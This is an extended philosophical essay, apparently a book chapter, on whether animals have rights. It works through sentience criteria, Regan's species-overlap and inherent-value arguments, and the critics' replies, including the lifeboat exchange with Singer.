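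Frey's claim that all beliefs consist in holding sentences true also seems to lead to an infinite regress. Holding a sentence true seems to mean believing that it is true, and that belief must then consist in holding another sentence true, and so on. Frey could stop the regress by saying that holding a sentence true is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as agreeing when someone says it. He would then need to explain why a dog's dispositions to behave can't amount to beliefs as well.

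Dogs behave as if they had beliefs. Suppose a dog sees someone shut its bone in the kitchen, and scratches at the kitchen door. Then someone carries the bone into the garden while the dog watches, and the dog goes to the back door instead. The simplest explanation is that it wants the bone and has changed its mind about where the bone is. Frey could object that nobody can say exactly what the dog believes, since it doesn't know that bones come from skeletons. But many toddlers don't know that either, and a dog or a toddler can still have a belief about a bone even if that belief is vague.

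Pain poses a problem for step 2. *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (KBJ, 2008) quotes a passage where Frey denies that farmers could factory-farm animals without making them suffer. "Animals can suffer," Frey wrote, "which they could not unless they were conscious". A suffering pig is badly off in a way that a tractor without oil is not. Perhaps being in pain includes wanting the pain to stop, in which case the pig has a desire without a corresponding sentence. Or perhaps pain is bad for the pig even if the pig has no desires, in which case step 2 is false.

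Frey adds that animals lack the reflective awareness that allows people to see their experiences and acts as their own. KBJ replies that this may be why animals aren't responsible for what they do, but that they can still have a right not to suffer. This seems right, because a person with a severe toothache doesn't have to reflect that the toothache is hers for it to be bad for her.

### From adults to trees

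Under the will theory, a competent adult can have rights, but an infant, a pig, a salmon, a shrimp, an oyster and a tree cannot. The theory groups the infant with the tree, which is a good reason to doubt it, at least as an account of which beings people can wrong.

Under the interest theory, both adults and infants can hold rights. Kramer supports infants' rights partly by pointing out that most infants grow into ordinary adults. Bowen objects that an interest theorist should look at the infant's own interests, and a hungry infant already has some. A man in a coma is a harder case. If he might recover, he has an interest in recovering. If he never will, an interest theorist could appeal to his earlier wishes. Feinberg thought that some interests, such as the interest in having one's will carried out, can survive even death.

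A pig feels pain, looks for food and avoids things that have hurt it. On the interest theory it can have rights, unless rights also require something else, such as moral agency, as Carl Cohen claims. It is less clear whether anything feels good or bad to some other animals. If nothing does, most interest theorists would say that these animals have no interests.

Jonathan Birch and colleagues developed an influential set of criteria for judging this in 2021. *Animal Rights* describes the criteria, which include four about an animal's nervous system and its responses to harm and four about more complex behaviour:

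1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that bring together different kinds of information.
3. Its nociceptors have connections to those regions.
4. It responds to harm as if in pain, and anaesthetics or painkillers can alter the response.
5. It balances avoiding a threat against getting a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly after an injury or threat.
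7. It learns about harmful stimuli in ways that go beyond simple conditioning or getting used to them.
8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

Researchers look for evidence on each criterion and say how confident they are that the animal meets it. No single criterion is decisive. An animal could have nociceptors and pull away from a hot surface by reflex without feeling anything, but it is harder to explain why an injured animal would seek out a painkiller if nothing hurt. Evidence for the fifth and seventh criteria also suggests that an animal has expectations. This would help to answer Feinberg, who doubted that a creature without even rudimentary beliefs has interests.

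Most researchers think all vertebrates, including salmon, are sentient. A vocal minority, including Brian Key in 2015 and Ben Diggles and colleagues in 2024, disagrees about fish, partly because fish have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. They could still be right that fish feel nothing, but the lack of a neocortex doesn't establish it, because other parts of a fish's brain might produce pain. Birds also lack a neocortex of the mammalian kind, and few people now doubt that chickens can suffer.

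It is less certain that shrimps are sentient. Birch and colleagues concluded that there was enough evidence of sentience in decapod crustaceans, the group that includes shrimps, crayfish and lobsters, for British animal welfare law to treat them as sentient, and the 2022 statute followed their advice. They concluded the same about octopuses, squids and cuttlefish. They were judging how the law should classify whole groups of animals, so the evidence may not be equally good for every species. Their conclusion still makes it reasonable to think that shrimps probably have interests. Whether they do may matter a great deal, since farmers kill several times as many crustaceans as fish.

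Gibbons and colleagues reached a more tentative conclusion about insects in 2022. They found "strong evidence" that adult flies and cockroaches can feel pain and "substantial evidence" for several other groups, including bees, but did not recommend classifying any insects as sentient. If bees do feel pain, the vegan objection to honey might be based at least partly on their interests.

Oysters are molluscs, like octopuses, but we can infer little about them from the findings about octopuses. An oyster has small clusters of nerve cells instead of a centralised brain, so it would have difficulty meeting the second criterion and probably most of the behavioural ones. It shuts its shell when disturbed, but a Venus flytrap also closes when touched. Oysters may feel something, but there is much less reason to believe this of them than of shrimps. If oysters feel nothing, they have no rights on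 most versions of the interest theory, and vegans who refuse to eat them need a reason other than the oysters' rights.

It sounds natural to say that water is good for trees. Feinberg thought such talk usually reflects human interests. Gardeners pinch the dead flowers off a bush to stop it from making seeds, as it tends to do, and say it is flourishing when it produces more flowers. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that only a being with experiences can have interests in the full sense. Sagoff contrasts him with Christopher Stone, a lawyer who was willing to speak of his lawn's interest in being watered.

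Kramer uses "interest" more broadly than Stone did, so that even buildings and paintings have interests, because their condition can get better or worse. He doesn't conclude that paintings can have rights, and adds a separate test of moral status, in which he compares each kind of thing with competent human adults and considers whether the similarities matter morally. Bowen thinks the disagreement is mostly about words, since someone can exclude trees from holding rights either by saying that a being without consciousness has no interests or by saying that its interests don't count. On either approach, neglecting plants can still be wrong. In one of Raz's examples, a person has promised to water some plants while their owners are on holiday. If she forgets and the plants die, she has wronged the owners.

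## The argument that animals have rights if humans do

Under the interest theory, a pig can have a right to life, but someone could accept this and still think that only humans actually have one. In *The Moral Basis of Vegetarianism*, the American philosopher Tom Regan (1975) argued that this position is hard to defend, because the best reasons for believing that every human has a right to life are equally good reasons for believing that many animals have one.

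### Regan's conditional

Regan began his argument with pain, imagining "Human Farms" where people with severe mental disabilities live in crowded stalls until they are heavy enough for slaughter. Nearly everyone would condemn these farms, even if the pleasure of eating the meat far outweighed the victims' pain. A natural explanation is that the victims have a right not to suffer when they have done nothing to deserve it. But many pigs live in similar conditions and have done nothing to deserve it either. Anyone who condemns only the human farms has to explain why the people have this right and the pigs don't.

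As Regan realised, an argument about pain can't rule out a farm where animals live comfortably and die painlessly. So he added an argument about killing. It concerns a natural right to life, and it goes roughly like this:

1. All humans have an equal natural right to life only if something they have in common gives them that right.
2. Some humans can't reason, make free choices or think of themselves as selves, so none of these abilities is what gives all humans the right.
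3. The most plausible remaining candidate is that humans have interests, and that satisfying these interests makes their lives go better.
4. Many animals have interests of this kind too.
5. Nobody has found a better candidate that belongs to all humans and to no animals.
6. So if all humans have an equal natural right to life, there is equally good reason to think that many animals have it.

The species-overlap argument, which older texts call the argument from marginal cases, comes in at step 2. Humans vary a great deal in their abilities, as do animals, and the two ranges overlap. If a philosopher chooses a demanding ability, such as moral reasoning, then babies and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities lack it. If she chooses one that babies have, such as the ability to feel pain, then pigs have it too. Bauer and Svolba describe this as a serious objection to the Kantian idea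 that humans are special because they are rational, though they think there is something right about the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that people with cognitive disabilities became test cases in this way in debates about animal experiments and abortion.

Regan supported step 3 by pointing out that when someone gets what she wants, she has experiences that are good in themselves, and just as good as anyone else's from satisfying a comparable desire. So perhaps each person has an equal right to pursue what she wants, and therefore a right to life, since she can't pursue anything once she is dead. This reasoning has the same weakness as Gewirth's, because it moves from what someone needs to what other people owe her. Regan wasn't sure it would survive scrutiny. But he only had to show that it was the most plausible argument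 for an equal human right to life and that it worked just as well for animals, because then rejecting it would remove its support for the human right too.

A critic might accept that pigs have a right to life but think it is weaker than a human's, because a pig's interests are cruder. Regan replied that some people care about little besides food and drink, "with occasional bursts of sympathy for a few", and that nobody thinks they have a weaker right to life than Aristotle's virtuous man.

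Step 3 has an exception that Regan handled badly. Babies with anencephaly have a brain stem but lack most of the rest of the brain, and probably never want or feel anything. Regan thought there was good reason not to call someone a "human being" if they never had any interests and never would. This keeps it true that all humans have interests only by changing what "human" means. It would be more straightforward to say that a few humans may not have the right. Anyone who is certain that every living human has a right to life will reject step 3 and need another explanation of where the right comes from.

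One suggestion is that human life has a special worth that people can recognise just by thinking about it. Regan said he had thought about it and recognised no such worth. He added that people should be suspicious of this method, because some groups have claimed to perceive a special worth in themselves that other humans lacked.

He ended by admitting that he hadn't shown that anyone, human or animal, has natural rights (he later tried to show directly that animals have rights, with a theory of inherent value), and that his argument would lose some of its force if there were no good reason to think that humans have them. But he thought much of the problem would remain. People who don't believe in rights still object to killing humans painlessly for the pleasure of others, and they need to explain why it would be acceptable to do this to a pig. So vegans who reject natural rights, as Bentham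 did, can still demand a relevant difference between humans and animals.

### Membership of a moral kind

Some philosophers reply that it is a mistake to examine humans one at a time. In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, Carl Cohen (1986) argued that rights exist only among beings who can make moral claims on each other and can see that what is just may conflict with what they want. A man with advanced dementia can't make moral judgments any more than a mouse can, but Cohen said that this ability "is not a test to be administered to human beings one by one". On his view, the man keeps his rights because humans are the kind of being that can make such judgments. If Cohen is right, step 5 of Regan's argument is false, because all humans and no animals belong to a kind that governs itself morally.

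Cohen also thought it made no sense to ask whether a baby zebra has a right not to be eaten by a lion. Regan had already answered a similar objection about wolves and lambs by arguing that a lamb can have rights only against beings who are morally responsible for what they do. The wolf therefore doesn't violate the lamb's rights, but a shepherd might. People with very severe mental disabilities may likewise hurt someone without violating anyone's rights.

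The main difficulty is defining a "kind". Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, points out that every individual belongs to many kinds. A baby is a human being, but it is also a sentient being and a thing on earth. Some sentient beings are moral agents, so a pig shares a kind with moral agents just as the baby does. Most things on earth are not moral agents, so if "things on earth" were the kind that mattered, nobody would have rights. Nobis also compares the baby to a student who has failed every exam. Her classmates' good results don't mean that she passes the course.

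Cohen could say that species is more important than these other groupings. A woman who can't reason has an impairment, while a pig that can't reason may be healthy, and it is hard to explain this difference without mentioning their species. The philosopher Neil Levy defended Cohen by treating species as the only kind relevant to rights. But the impairment mainly explains why the woman is unfortunate, and perhaps why others should give her extra help. It doesn't explain why the pig, which hasn't had the same misfortune, should have no right against harm.

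The example of the student is not decisive either, because people sometimes get a status from a group without earning it. A baby can be a French citizen because her parents are, although she can't do most of the things that citizens do. But a law makes her a citizen, and a moral right is supposed to hold without any law. Cohen therefore needs some other account of how most humans' abilities give rights to humans who lack them.

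Regan tested the idea by imagining a few extraterrestrials who can reason morally because of a rare genetic accident, although the rest of their species can't. They would surely have rights. Nobis (2016), in *Tom Regan on ‘Kind’ Arguments Against Animal Rights and For Human Rights*, thinks Cohen could agree, because the extraterrestrials belong to the kind "moral agent". But they belong to it because of their own abilities, and by that standard a baby doesn't belong. Cohen could say that someone has rights if she is a moral agent or if her species typically produces moral agents. He would then have two separate grounds for rights and would have to show that no third ground includes pigs.

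Michael Fox, another defender of animal experiments, similarly argued that rights require autonomy but that all humans have them as members of an autonomous species. Villanueva's *Against Animal Liberation*, a history of the replies to Peter Singer, describes Regan's objection that these claims are inconsistent, because if some humans have rights without being autonomous, then rights don't require autonomy. Fox published a book defending his theory in 1986, and a year later renounced it as "arrogant" and "an embarrassment".

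Even if Cohen's theory is correct, it is a weaker defence of eating meat than it may seem. Cohen believed that people have obligations to animals even though animals have no rights. He thought he owed his dog exercise and veterinary care, for example. He also thought people should avoid causing animals pain as far as they reasonably can, and Nobis points out that this principle would condemn most farming. Cohen wrote that nobody could coherently oppose killing animals in laboratories while eating them. He meant this as a criticism of opponents of animal research, but a vegan can agree with it.

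### What someone could have been

A woman who suffered brain damage at birth might otherwise have grown up to be a lawyer, whereas a pig never could have. Shelly Kagan thinks this difference may be what most people have in mind when they treat the two differently.

In a lecture described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, Kagan observed that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. So most people are probably not guilty of "speciesism", a word Richard Ryder coined for prejudice in favour of one's own species. They seem to care about persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings. To account for humans who are not persons, Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, proposes "modal personism", the view that someone who could have been a person also has a higher moral status than an animal. He isn't confident that this view can be defended.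 It concerns how much someone's interests count, which he thinks is a matter of degree, but someone who believes in rights could use the same idea to decide who has them.

It is hard to see why it should matter what someone could have been. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, gives the example of a football kicker who misses a field goal that he could easily have made. His supporters may regret it more than if he had never had a chance, but his team doesn't get any points. DeGrazia accepts that people may regret that a disabled person did not develop normally, but he doubts that this raises her moral status.

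He also imagines two infants who lack working cerebral hemispheres, one because something went wrong in the womb and the other because of a genetic cause. Kagan is inclined to think that an individual couldn't have existed with a very different set of genes. If so, the first infant could have been a person but the second couldn't, and modal personism gives a higher status only to the first, which is strange because the infants are otherwise the same. Kagan doesn't seem to mind much. According to McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, Kagan's intuition is that a human who really couldn't have been a person would have no higher status than an animal with similar mental abilities. So modal personism doesn't protect every human, and it may exclude more of them than Kagan thinks. McMahan believes that each of us is essentially a mind, so nobody existed in our bodies before they became capable of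 consciousness. On that view, if brain damage occurs before consciousness begins, there was never anyone who could have become a person. McMahan thinks this is true of most people with severe cognitive impairments, though his theory of identity is controversial.

Potential that hasn't been lost raises another problem. A healthy newborn is not yet a person in Kagan's sense, but she can still become one, and it would be absurd to think that she matters less than an infant who has lost that chance. But if her potential counts, then presumably a fetus's does too, and many people who appeal to potential to exclude animals don't want to conclude that abortion is usually wrong. Some do accept that conclusion, and the comparison won't trouble them.

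McMahan and DeGrazia both suggest that dogs might have the relevant potential one day. Suppose scientists invent a treatment that makes a dog's brain grow for several years, until the dog can reason as well as an adult human. Once the treatment exists, any ordinary dog could become a person. It seems odd that this invention could raise the moral status of every dog, including dogs that never receive the treatment. McMahan considers replying that a baby's potential is internal while the dog's depends on outside help, but a baby needs a lot of outside help too, and he thinks the difference is only one of degree.

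Matthew Liao avoids this difficulty by basing rights on something people already have. According to Nobis, Liao holds that a being has basic rights if it has the genetic or physical basis for moral agency. An injury may prevent someone from ever becoming a moral agent, but it usually doesn't change her genes. An untreated dog doesn't have those genes, whatever scientists might be able to do to it.

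Nobis objects that the theory is ad hoc, because having the genetic basis for an ability doesn't give someone the rights that go with that ability in any other case. A man who has gone blind may still have genes for good eyesight, but they don't entitle him to drive. Liao could reply that basic rights differ from the right to drive, which exists for a special purpose. He would still have to explain why a gene that has no effect on how someone's life goes should matter so much. His theory is also about what is enough for having rights, not what is necessary. A pig could lack the genes for moral agency and still have a right to life for some other reason, such as its interests.

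### Rights for the sake of stability

In his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*, Peter Carruthers gave a quite different reason for granting rights to all humans. As a contractualist, he thinks moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to live by if they chose them together without knowing their positions in society. Since these agents choose the rules to govern their dealings with each other, they have no reason to give rights to animals. Babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities aren't rational agents either, so they might seem to get no rights.

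Carruthers replied that the agents would choose to protect humans who aren't rational anyway. People love their children and elderly parents whether or not they are rational, and few would willingly support a society that allowed them to be killed. He also argued that it would be dangerous to give rights only to rational humans. There is no sharp line between a baby and a child who can reason, or between a forgetful old man and one who no longer understands anything, so officials might start by excluding people who clearly couldn't reason and go on to exclude people who were merely slow or unpopular. Giving rights to all humans would be much safer, because everyone can tell humans from other animals.

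These may be good reasons to have such a rule, but neither concerns what happens to the baby. Suppose a man tortures an orphan who has a severe disability and whom nobody loves. He does it in secret, so he doesn't frighten anyone or encourage officials to do anything. Most people think this is wrong because of what he does to the orphan, and that it would be wrong even if society were stable enough to survive it.

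Carruthers could answer that people shouldn't confuse the reason for a rule with what the rule requires. Perhaps people have a rule about keeping promises because it benefits everyone, but a man who breaks a promise to his sister still wrongs her. In the same way, the torturer wrongs the orphan, since the rule gives the orphan a right. This is a fairly good reply, but the right still depends on how other people happen to feel. Some ancient Greek cities allowed parents to abandon unwanted infants without collapsing. If the agents were choosing rules for people who felt that way, Carruthers' argument from stability would give them no reason to grant those infants rights.

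The argument about officials gives a reason to include all humans but no reason to exclude pigs, since including them wouldn't make any human less safe. Carruthers excludes pigs because only rational agents choose the rules, and they choose them for their own benefit. Other contractualists, such as Mark Rowlands, think the agents shouldn't know whether they will turn out to be rational, or even which species they will belong to. The agents would then want some protection in case they turned out to be pigs. Carruthers rejected changes of this sort because they build a moral belief about animals into the contract. But deciding that only the interests of rational agents should shape the contract also takes a moral belief, and Regan and Carruthers disagree mostly about that belief.

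### Looking after our own

Perhaps people owe more to other humans because they have a special relationship with them. Bonnie Steinbock argued in 1978 that human interests count for more than those of animals, partly because humans are more intelligent. She admitted that this didn't explain why it would be worse to experiment on a human who was less intelligent than the animal. According to Villanueva, Steinbock put her horror at such experiments down to sentiment and a feeling that people should care for the less fortunate. She conceded that this "may not be a moral emotion", but she thought it could still be reasonable to act on it. She suggested that it isn't racist for people to give special care to members of their own race, as long as they don't think that only their own race deserves it.

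Special relationships can give people extra duties. A father should feed his own daughter before a stranger's, but he may not take a stranger's kidney to save her, even though he loves her more. Similarly, if animals have a right not to be harmed, people's special concern for other humans can justify helping humans first but not harming animals. Showing that animals lack this right would require a different argument.

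Oscar Horta argued in a 2014 article about species overlap that the argument applies to relationships as well as to abilities. Some humans have no family, no friends and no one who feels sympathy for them, while some dogs have owners who would do almost anything for them. If rights came from relationships like these, the dogs would have them and some humans wouldn't. A defender of Steinbock could say that even the loneliest human is related to other humans by species. But this doesn't explain why that relationship should matter morally when many closer ones don't give anyone permission to harm outsiders.

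### Frey's willingness to be consistent

R. G. Frey took the opposite approach and accepted that some humans may have no more protection than some animals. In 1977 he considered three ways of giving rights to all humans and to no animals. Babies might have rights because they will become rational, people with severe disabilities because they resemble other humans in other respects, and all humans because they have immortal souls. Frey thought that if none of these worked, there was no basis for treating such humans differently from animals. Dale Jamieson and Regan pointed out in reply that infant apes might also qualify through potential or similarity. The argument about souls would separate all humans from all animals, but it needs evidence that only humans have souls. It is also a strange defence of killing animals, because a being with no life after death would seem to lose more by dying.

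Frey had once denied that animals have interests, but Villanueva reports that by 1988 he accepted that their pain was as much an evil as human pain. He still thought that most human lives were richer than animal lives and therefore worth more. But some human lives are no richer than those of some animals, and Frey supported animal experiments for their medical benefits, so he concluded that he had to contemplate using humans with very severe impairments in the same experiments. If people could not bring themselves to agree to this, he wrote, "the case for anti-vivisectionism becomes stronger".

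A utilitarian like Frey can give reasons against such experiments in practice, since they would distress the victims' families and frighten other people. Those reasons don't apply to an orphan whom nobody would miss. Frey's position is very hard to believe, but it is consistent, which shows that someone can reject animal rights without contradiction despite the species-overlap argument. The position also doesn't easily extend to eating meat, because Frey was appealing to cures for serious diseases. Someone who defended eating meat in the same way would have to accept, at least in principle, killing the orphan for a slightly more enjoyable meal.

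### Whether the comparison degrades disabled people

Many people find this discussion offensive, and some philosophers think they are right to. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has objected for years to philosophers who compare people like her daughter with animals. People have used such comparisons to justify confining, sterilising and killing disabled people. Kittay also thinks the comparisons are often ignorant, because philosophers who make them tend to list what disabled people can't do and know little about their lives. Her daughter loves music and is deeply attached to the people around her.

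According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay would say that no argument should persuade people that it might be acceptable to use a human who can't consent in painful and dangerous experiments that won't benefit him. McMahan thinks that even convictions this firm need examining, especially if they conflict with other convictions, and Singer gives them no special authority.

Regan could accept what Kittay says about this conviction. His argument takes the rights of disabled people for granted and tries to show that animals have rights too. Singer has also said that he wants to raise the status of animals, not lower that of any human. Kittay still has reason to worry. Frey concluded from the same comparison that it might be acceptable to experiment on some humans, and Singer thinks that killing is especially wrong when the victim is aware of having a future, which gives some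 humans' lives less protection than others'.

The argument may not need to compare disabled adults with pigs. It could instead use the example of a baby with an incurable illness who will die before her first birthday. Her mind may be ordinary for her age, but she can't reason about morality, never has and never will. She still seems to have a right not to be killed for meat, and Regan can ask what gives her that right. Cohen can answer that she belongs to a moral species, and Kagan that she could have been a person, but those answers face the same objections as before.

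Alice Crary makes a deeper criticism. She thinks that simply being human is morally important, and that philosophers are wrong to suppose that a person's claim to respect must rest on what she can do. She is therefore rejecting step 1 of Regan's argument, or at least saying that what all humans have in common is just that they are human. She also thinks that being an animal matters in itself, so she isn't defending factory farms. Her view may describe most people's feelings about the baby better than Regan's talk of interests does. But if being human matters without further explanation, it's difficult to see why being a pig wouldn't. And Superman would matter without being human, so being human can't be the only thing that gives someone rights.

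### Reasoning in either direction

Regan's argument says that if all humans have a right to life, many animals probably have one too. Someone who is sure that all humans have this right can conclude that the animals do, but someone equally sure that pigs don't have it can conclude instead that some humans don't either. Both inferences are equally logical, so the choice between them depends on which starting belief is more credible. Most people are much surer that it would be wrong to kill the sick baby for meat than that pigs have no right to life, so they should probably conclude that the animals have the right too.

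They might instead keep both beliefs and hope that somebody eventually finds the difference between the baby and the pig. This isn't irrational, since people are often right about things they can't explain. But defenders of the difference have been proposing candidates since the 1970s, and the ones above either leave out some humans or don't explain why animals should have no rights. Relying on an undiscovered difference becomes less reasonable as more of the proposed ones fail, particularly for people who benefit from believing that one exists.

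The argument also has to be made separately for each right. James Rachels, in *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*, recommends finding out why humans have a particular right and then checking whether the same reason applies to animals. He thinks only humans have a right to worship as they please, because only humans have religious beliefs. It is less clear whether only humans have a right to property. John Locke thought people own what they produce because they own their labour, and a squirrel that buries acorns has laboured for them too.

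Even a shared right might not be absolute. Regan thought killing animals could be justified if it prevented a much greater evil, if there was realistically no other way to prevent that evil, and if there was very good reason to expect the killing to work. He suggested that hunting by Arctic peoples might meet these conditions. He didn't think the taste of meat could justify killing animals, any more than it could justify the human farms.

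Whether a hen has a right to life therefore depends on why it is wrong to kill the sick baby. If it is wrong because she would lose several months of warmth, milk and company, then a hen with a few good years ahead of her also has something to lose. If the baby has only a right not to suffer, and killing her painlessly would be wrong for some other reason, such as her parents' grief, then the hen may also have only a right not to suffer.

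## Two theories on which animals have rights

Regan's 1975 argument left open whether anyone has rights. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued directly that many animals do. Christine Korsgaard reached a similar conclusion in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), although she started from Kant, who thought animals were things. The two theories share few premises, so an objection to one often doesn't affect the other.

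### How Regan arrived at inherent value

Regan argued for his theory largely by ruling out others. Animals Voice's *The Case for Animal Rights* reprints a 1985 essay in which he summarised the book. He begins with indirect-duty views, on which a neighbour who kicks your dog may wrong you but doesn't wrong the dog. Regan thought no rational person could believe either of two possible defences of this view, that dogs feel nothing or that only human pain matters.

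Regan took more seriously the view, related to Carruthers', that morality is an agreement among people who can understand its terms. He replied that such an agreement could be monstrous to anyone left out. Under such an agreement, for example, apartheid would not be wrong if few white South Africans minded it. John Rawls's version avoids this by making the parties ignore facts such as their race and sex. But Regan thought that even this version left people with no direct duties to small children, who don't yet have a sense of justice.

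Regan rejected the view that people owe animals only kindness and the avoidance of cruelty, because kindness and cruelty are mostly matters of motive. A racist can be sincerely kind to members of his own race at other people's expense. A slaughterman may kill pigs all day without any cruelty, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to kill them.

Utilitarians do recognise direct duties to animals, but Regan thought they valued the wrong thing. He wrote that on their view a person or animal is like a cup that holds sweet or bitter liquids, and only the liquids have value. He imagined Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and bad-tempered but not ill. Her nephew will inherit her money eventually. If he kills her now, he can give a large sum to a children's hospital, and a crooked doctor will help him hide the crime. If killing her produces the most satisfaction overall, a utilitarian apparently has to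 say that the nephew did his duty.

A utilitarian can reject the comparison with a cup, because she may care about satisfaction only for the sake of whoever has it. That doesn't help Aunt Bea, though. Hare's answer, that people should follow good general principles without calculating, helps somewhat more, but it has the same weakness here as in the case of the innocent man and the riot. The example gives a good reason to look for another theory. It doesn't show that the other theory should be Regan's, which goes roughly like this:

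1. People have inherent value, which doesn't depend on how happy, talented or useful they are.
2. Everyone who has inherent value has it equally.
3. Humans who can't reason have it too.
4. The most important thing these humans share with other people is that each is the subject of a life.
5. Many animals are also subjects of a life.
6. So these animals have inherent value, equal to that of people.
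7. Anyone with inherent value has a right to respectful treatment, so nobody may treat them as if they existed as a resource for others.

Besides being sentient, a subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memory, emotions, a sense of the future, the ability to act in pursuit of goals, and a welfare that doesn't depend on anyone else's interests. Regan held that being a subject-of-a-life is enough for inherent value, but he left open whether beings that aren't subjects-of-a-life might have it too.

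He defended step 2 by arguing that if inherent value came in degrees, according to intelligence or virtue, some people would have less of it than others, an idea of the kind Aristotle used to defend slavery. Steps 3 and 4 rely on the species-overlap argument, so anyone who accepted Cohen's or Kagan's replies to it won't accept those steps.

Step 1 is an assumption. Regan thought people should accept it because a theory that includes it does better overall than its rivals on five tests: consistency, precision, scope, simplicity and fit with the moral beliefs people hold after careful thought. The philosopher Jan Narveson objected that two contradictory principles could both fit such beliefs. In a new preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) answered that fit was only one of the five tests, and admitted that a theory could do well on all of them without being true. The tests still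 seem a reasonable standard, since hardly any moral theory could meet a higher one.

Step 7 implies that commercial animal farming should end. Regan thought the suffering on farms was a symptom of something worse, which is that farmers treat animals as a renewable resource. Giving the animals more space or raising "happy" cows doesn't change that.

Regan applied the argument most confidently to mentally normal mammals at least a year old. He chose this line to avoid disputes, but farmers usually slaughter pigs at about six months and chickens at a few weeks, so most farmed animals fall below it. He recommended treating an animal as a subject-of-a-life if it might be one. He later said there was abundant reason to include birds, and that fish might qualify.

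### The lifeboat

Abbate (2016), in *How to Help when It Hurts*, distinguishes two rights in Regan's theory. The right to respectful treatment is absolute, while the right not to be harmed can be overridden, though never merely because others would benefit. Regan's theory is therefore stricter than a theory of threshold rights, and it seems to forbid the vet from taking the healthy dog's blood, unless a needle prick is too slight to count as a harm.

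Regan proposed two principles for cases where a person can't avoid harming someone. Suppose a river is about to flood, and a woman has to open one of two gates. If one gate would drown a single horse and the other would drown five, she should open the first. Regan called this the miniride principle, because it minimises the overriding of rights. It applies only when the harms to each individual are comparable. When they aren't, the worse-off principle applies. If one gate would drown a single horse and the other would lame fifty, she should open the second, because the drowned horse would be worse off than any of the lamed ones.

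Regan's most famous example involves four ordinary adults and a dog in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them leaves it. He thought it would be permissible for the people to throw the dog overboard. He reasoned that death harms someone by taking away future opportunities for satisfaction, and that each person would lose more of these, and more varied ones, than the dog would. Since the worse-off principle compares individuals one at a time, Regan would have sacrificed any number of dogs, even a million, to save one person.

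Peter Singer reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in January 1985. He asked how dogs and people could have equal inherent value if a person's life was worth more because it contained more opportunities for satisfaction. Regan answered that an individual's value is different from the value of that individual's life. A doctor may think that all her patients matter equally and still treat a heart attack before a sprained ankle. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues that Regan abandoned his principles in the lifeboat case and was right to, but the doctor example suggests that he didn't have to abandon equality to save the people.

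Singer's objection about numbers is harder to answer. He asked whether Regan would also sacrifice a million dogs to save one chimpanzee, assuming that a chimpanzee has somewhat more to lose than a dog. The worse-off principle seems to require this. But if the choice were between one dog and a million other dogs with just as much to lose, the miniride principle would require saving the million. It is hard to believe that a small difference in what the one animal stands to lose could matter so much. Regan could call the harms to the dogs and the chimpanzee "comparable" and choose to save the larger number, but then he would need to say how large a difference has to be before the number of animals stops mattering.

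Singer also thought Regan was inconsistent about experiments. Regan would throw a million dogs out of a lifeboat to save one person, but he wouldn't allow a painless, fatal experiment on one dog to save any number of people. In The New York Review of Books that April, Regan replied that researchers force animals to run risks they would not otherwise run. The dog in the lifeboat is already in as much danger as everyone else, and nobody violated its rights by putting it there.

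In the same issue, Singer described a virus that infects both dogs and people. Scientists can find a cure only by performing fatal experiments on some of the victims. The infected dogs are in as much danger as the infected people, and nobody forced the danger on them, so Regan seems to have no objection to using the dogs. Since Regan ignored numbers in the lifeboat case, he would also have to prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one person, which even a utilitarian would reject. Singer also cited the philosopher Dale Jamieson's point that someone pulling drowning people or animals into a boat shouldn't first ask whether they fell or were pushed.

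In his 2004 preface, Regan answered that bringing an animal into a laboratory to use it for human benefit already violates its rights. In a comment published with the preface, a reader imagines a dog that is in the laboratory only because it belongs to one of the researchers. Everybody there, including the dog, then catches an unknown disease. Regan's answer doesn't cover this case, because nobody has violated the dog's rights before the people there start wondering whom to experiment on.

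Regan could have given a better reply. The people in the lifeboat only need to get rid of the dog's weight, and would be just as safe if it had never been there. The researchers need the dog itself, because without a victim to experiment on they can't find the cure. Someone who believes that animals are not resources can therefore object to using the infected dog, however it came to be infected, and still let the people in the boat save themselves. This makes Regan's views about one dog fairly consistent, though it doesn't make his view about the million dogs more plausible. The belief that animals are not resources also forbids a painless experiment on one animal that would cure all cancer. Singer couldn't believe that such an experiment would be wrong, and he said the same about one on a human at the animal's mental level. Anyone who agrees with Singer about the experiment on the animal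 should prefer threshold rights to Regan's absolute one.

Farming raises none of these difficulties. Farmers breed pigs to use them, and few people who eat pigs face anything like the lifeboat case. Singer wrote that, in practice, he and Regan fully agreed about farming.

### What inherent value is and who has it

Mary Anne Warren, an American philosopher, thought animals had rights but rejected Regan's account of them. Warren (1986), in *Difficulties With the Strong Animal Rights Position*, complained that he mostly defined inherent value by what it isn't, distinguishing it from happiness, usefulness and any mental ability. Regan also allowed that even trees and rocks might have it, so she found it hard to see why being a subject-of-a-life should be evidence of having it. If the reason is that such a being's life can go better or worse for it, all sentient animals should qualify, including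 those with very simple minds. She also found it unclear how inherent value leads to rights, since someone can think a mountain valuable in itself without thinking it has rights.

Regan could probably do without the concept of inherent value. He could say, as Raz's theory would allow, that a pig has a right not to be killed because its life matters to it. This would simplify his theory, but because interests differ in strength, it would also remove his main reason for thinking that a pig's right is equal to a person's.

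Warren also objected that the theory requires a sharp boundary. Inherent value doesn't come in degrees, but memory, self-awareness and a sense of the future presumably do. So a spider either has enough of these capacities to have the same right to life as a person or, unless something else gives it inherent value, has no such right. Giving every doubtful animal the benefit of the doubt would make life impossible, because people would have to stop swatting mosquitoes and have someone sweep ants from the path ahead of them.

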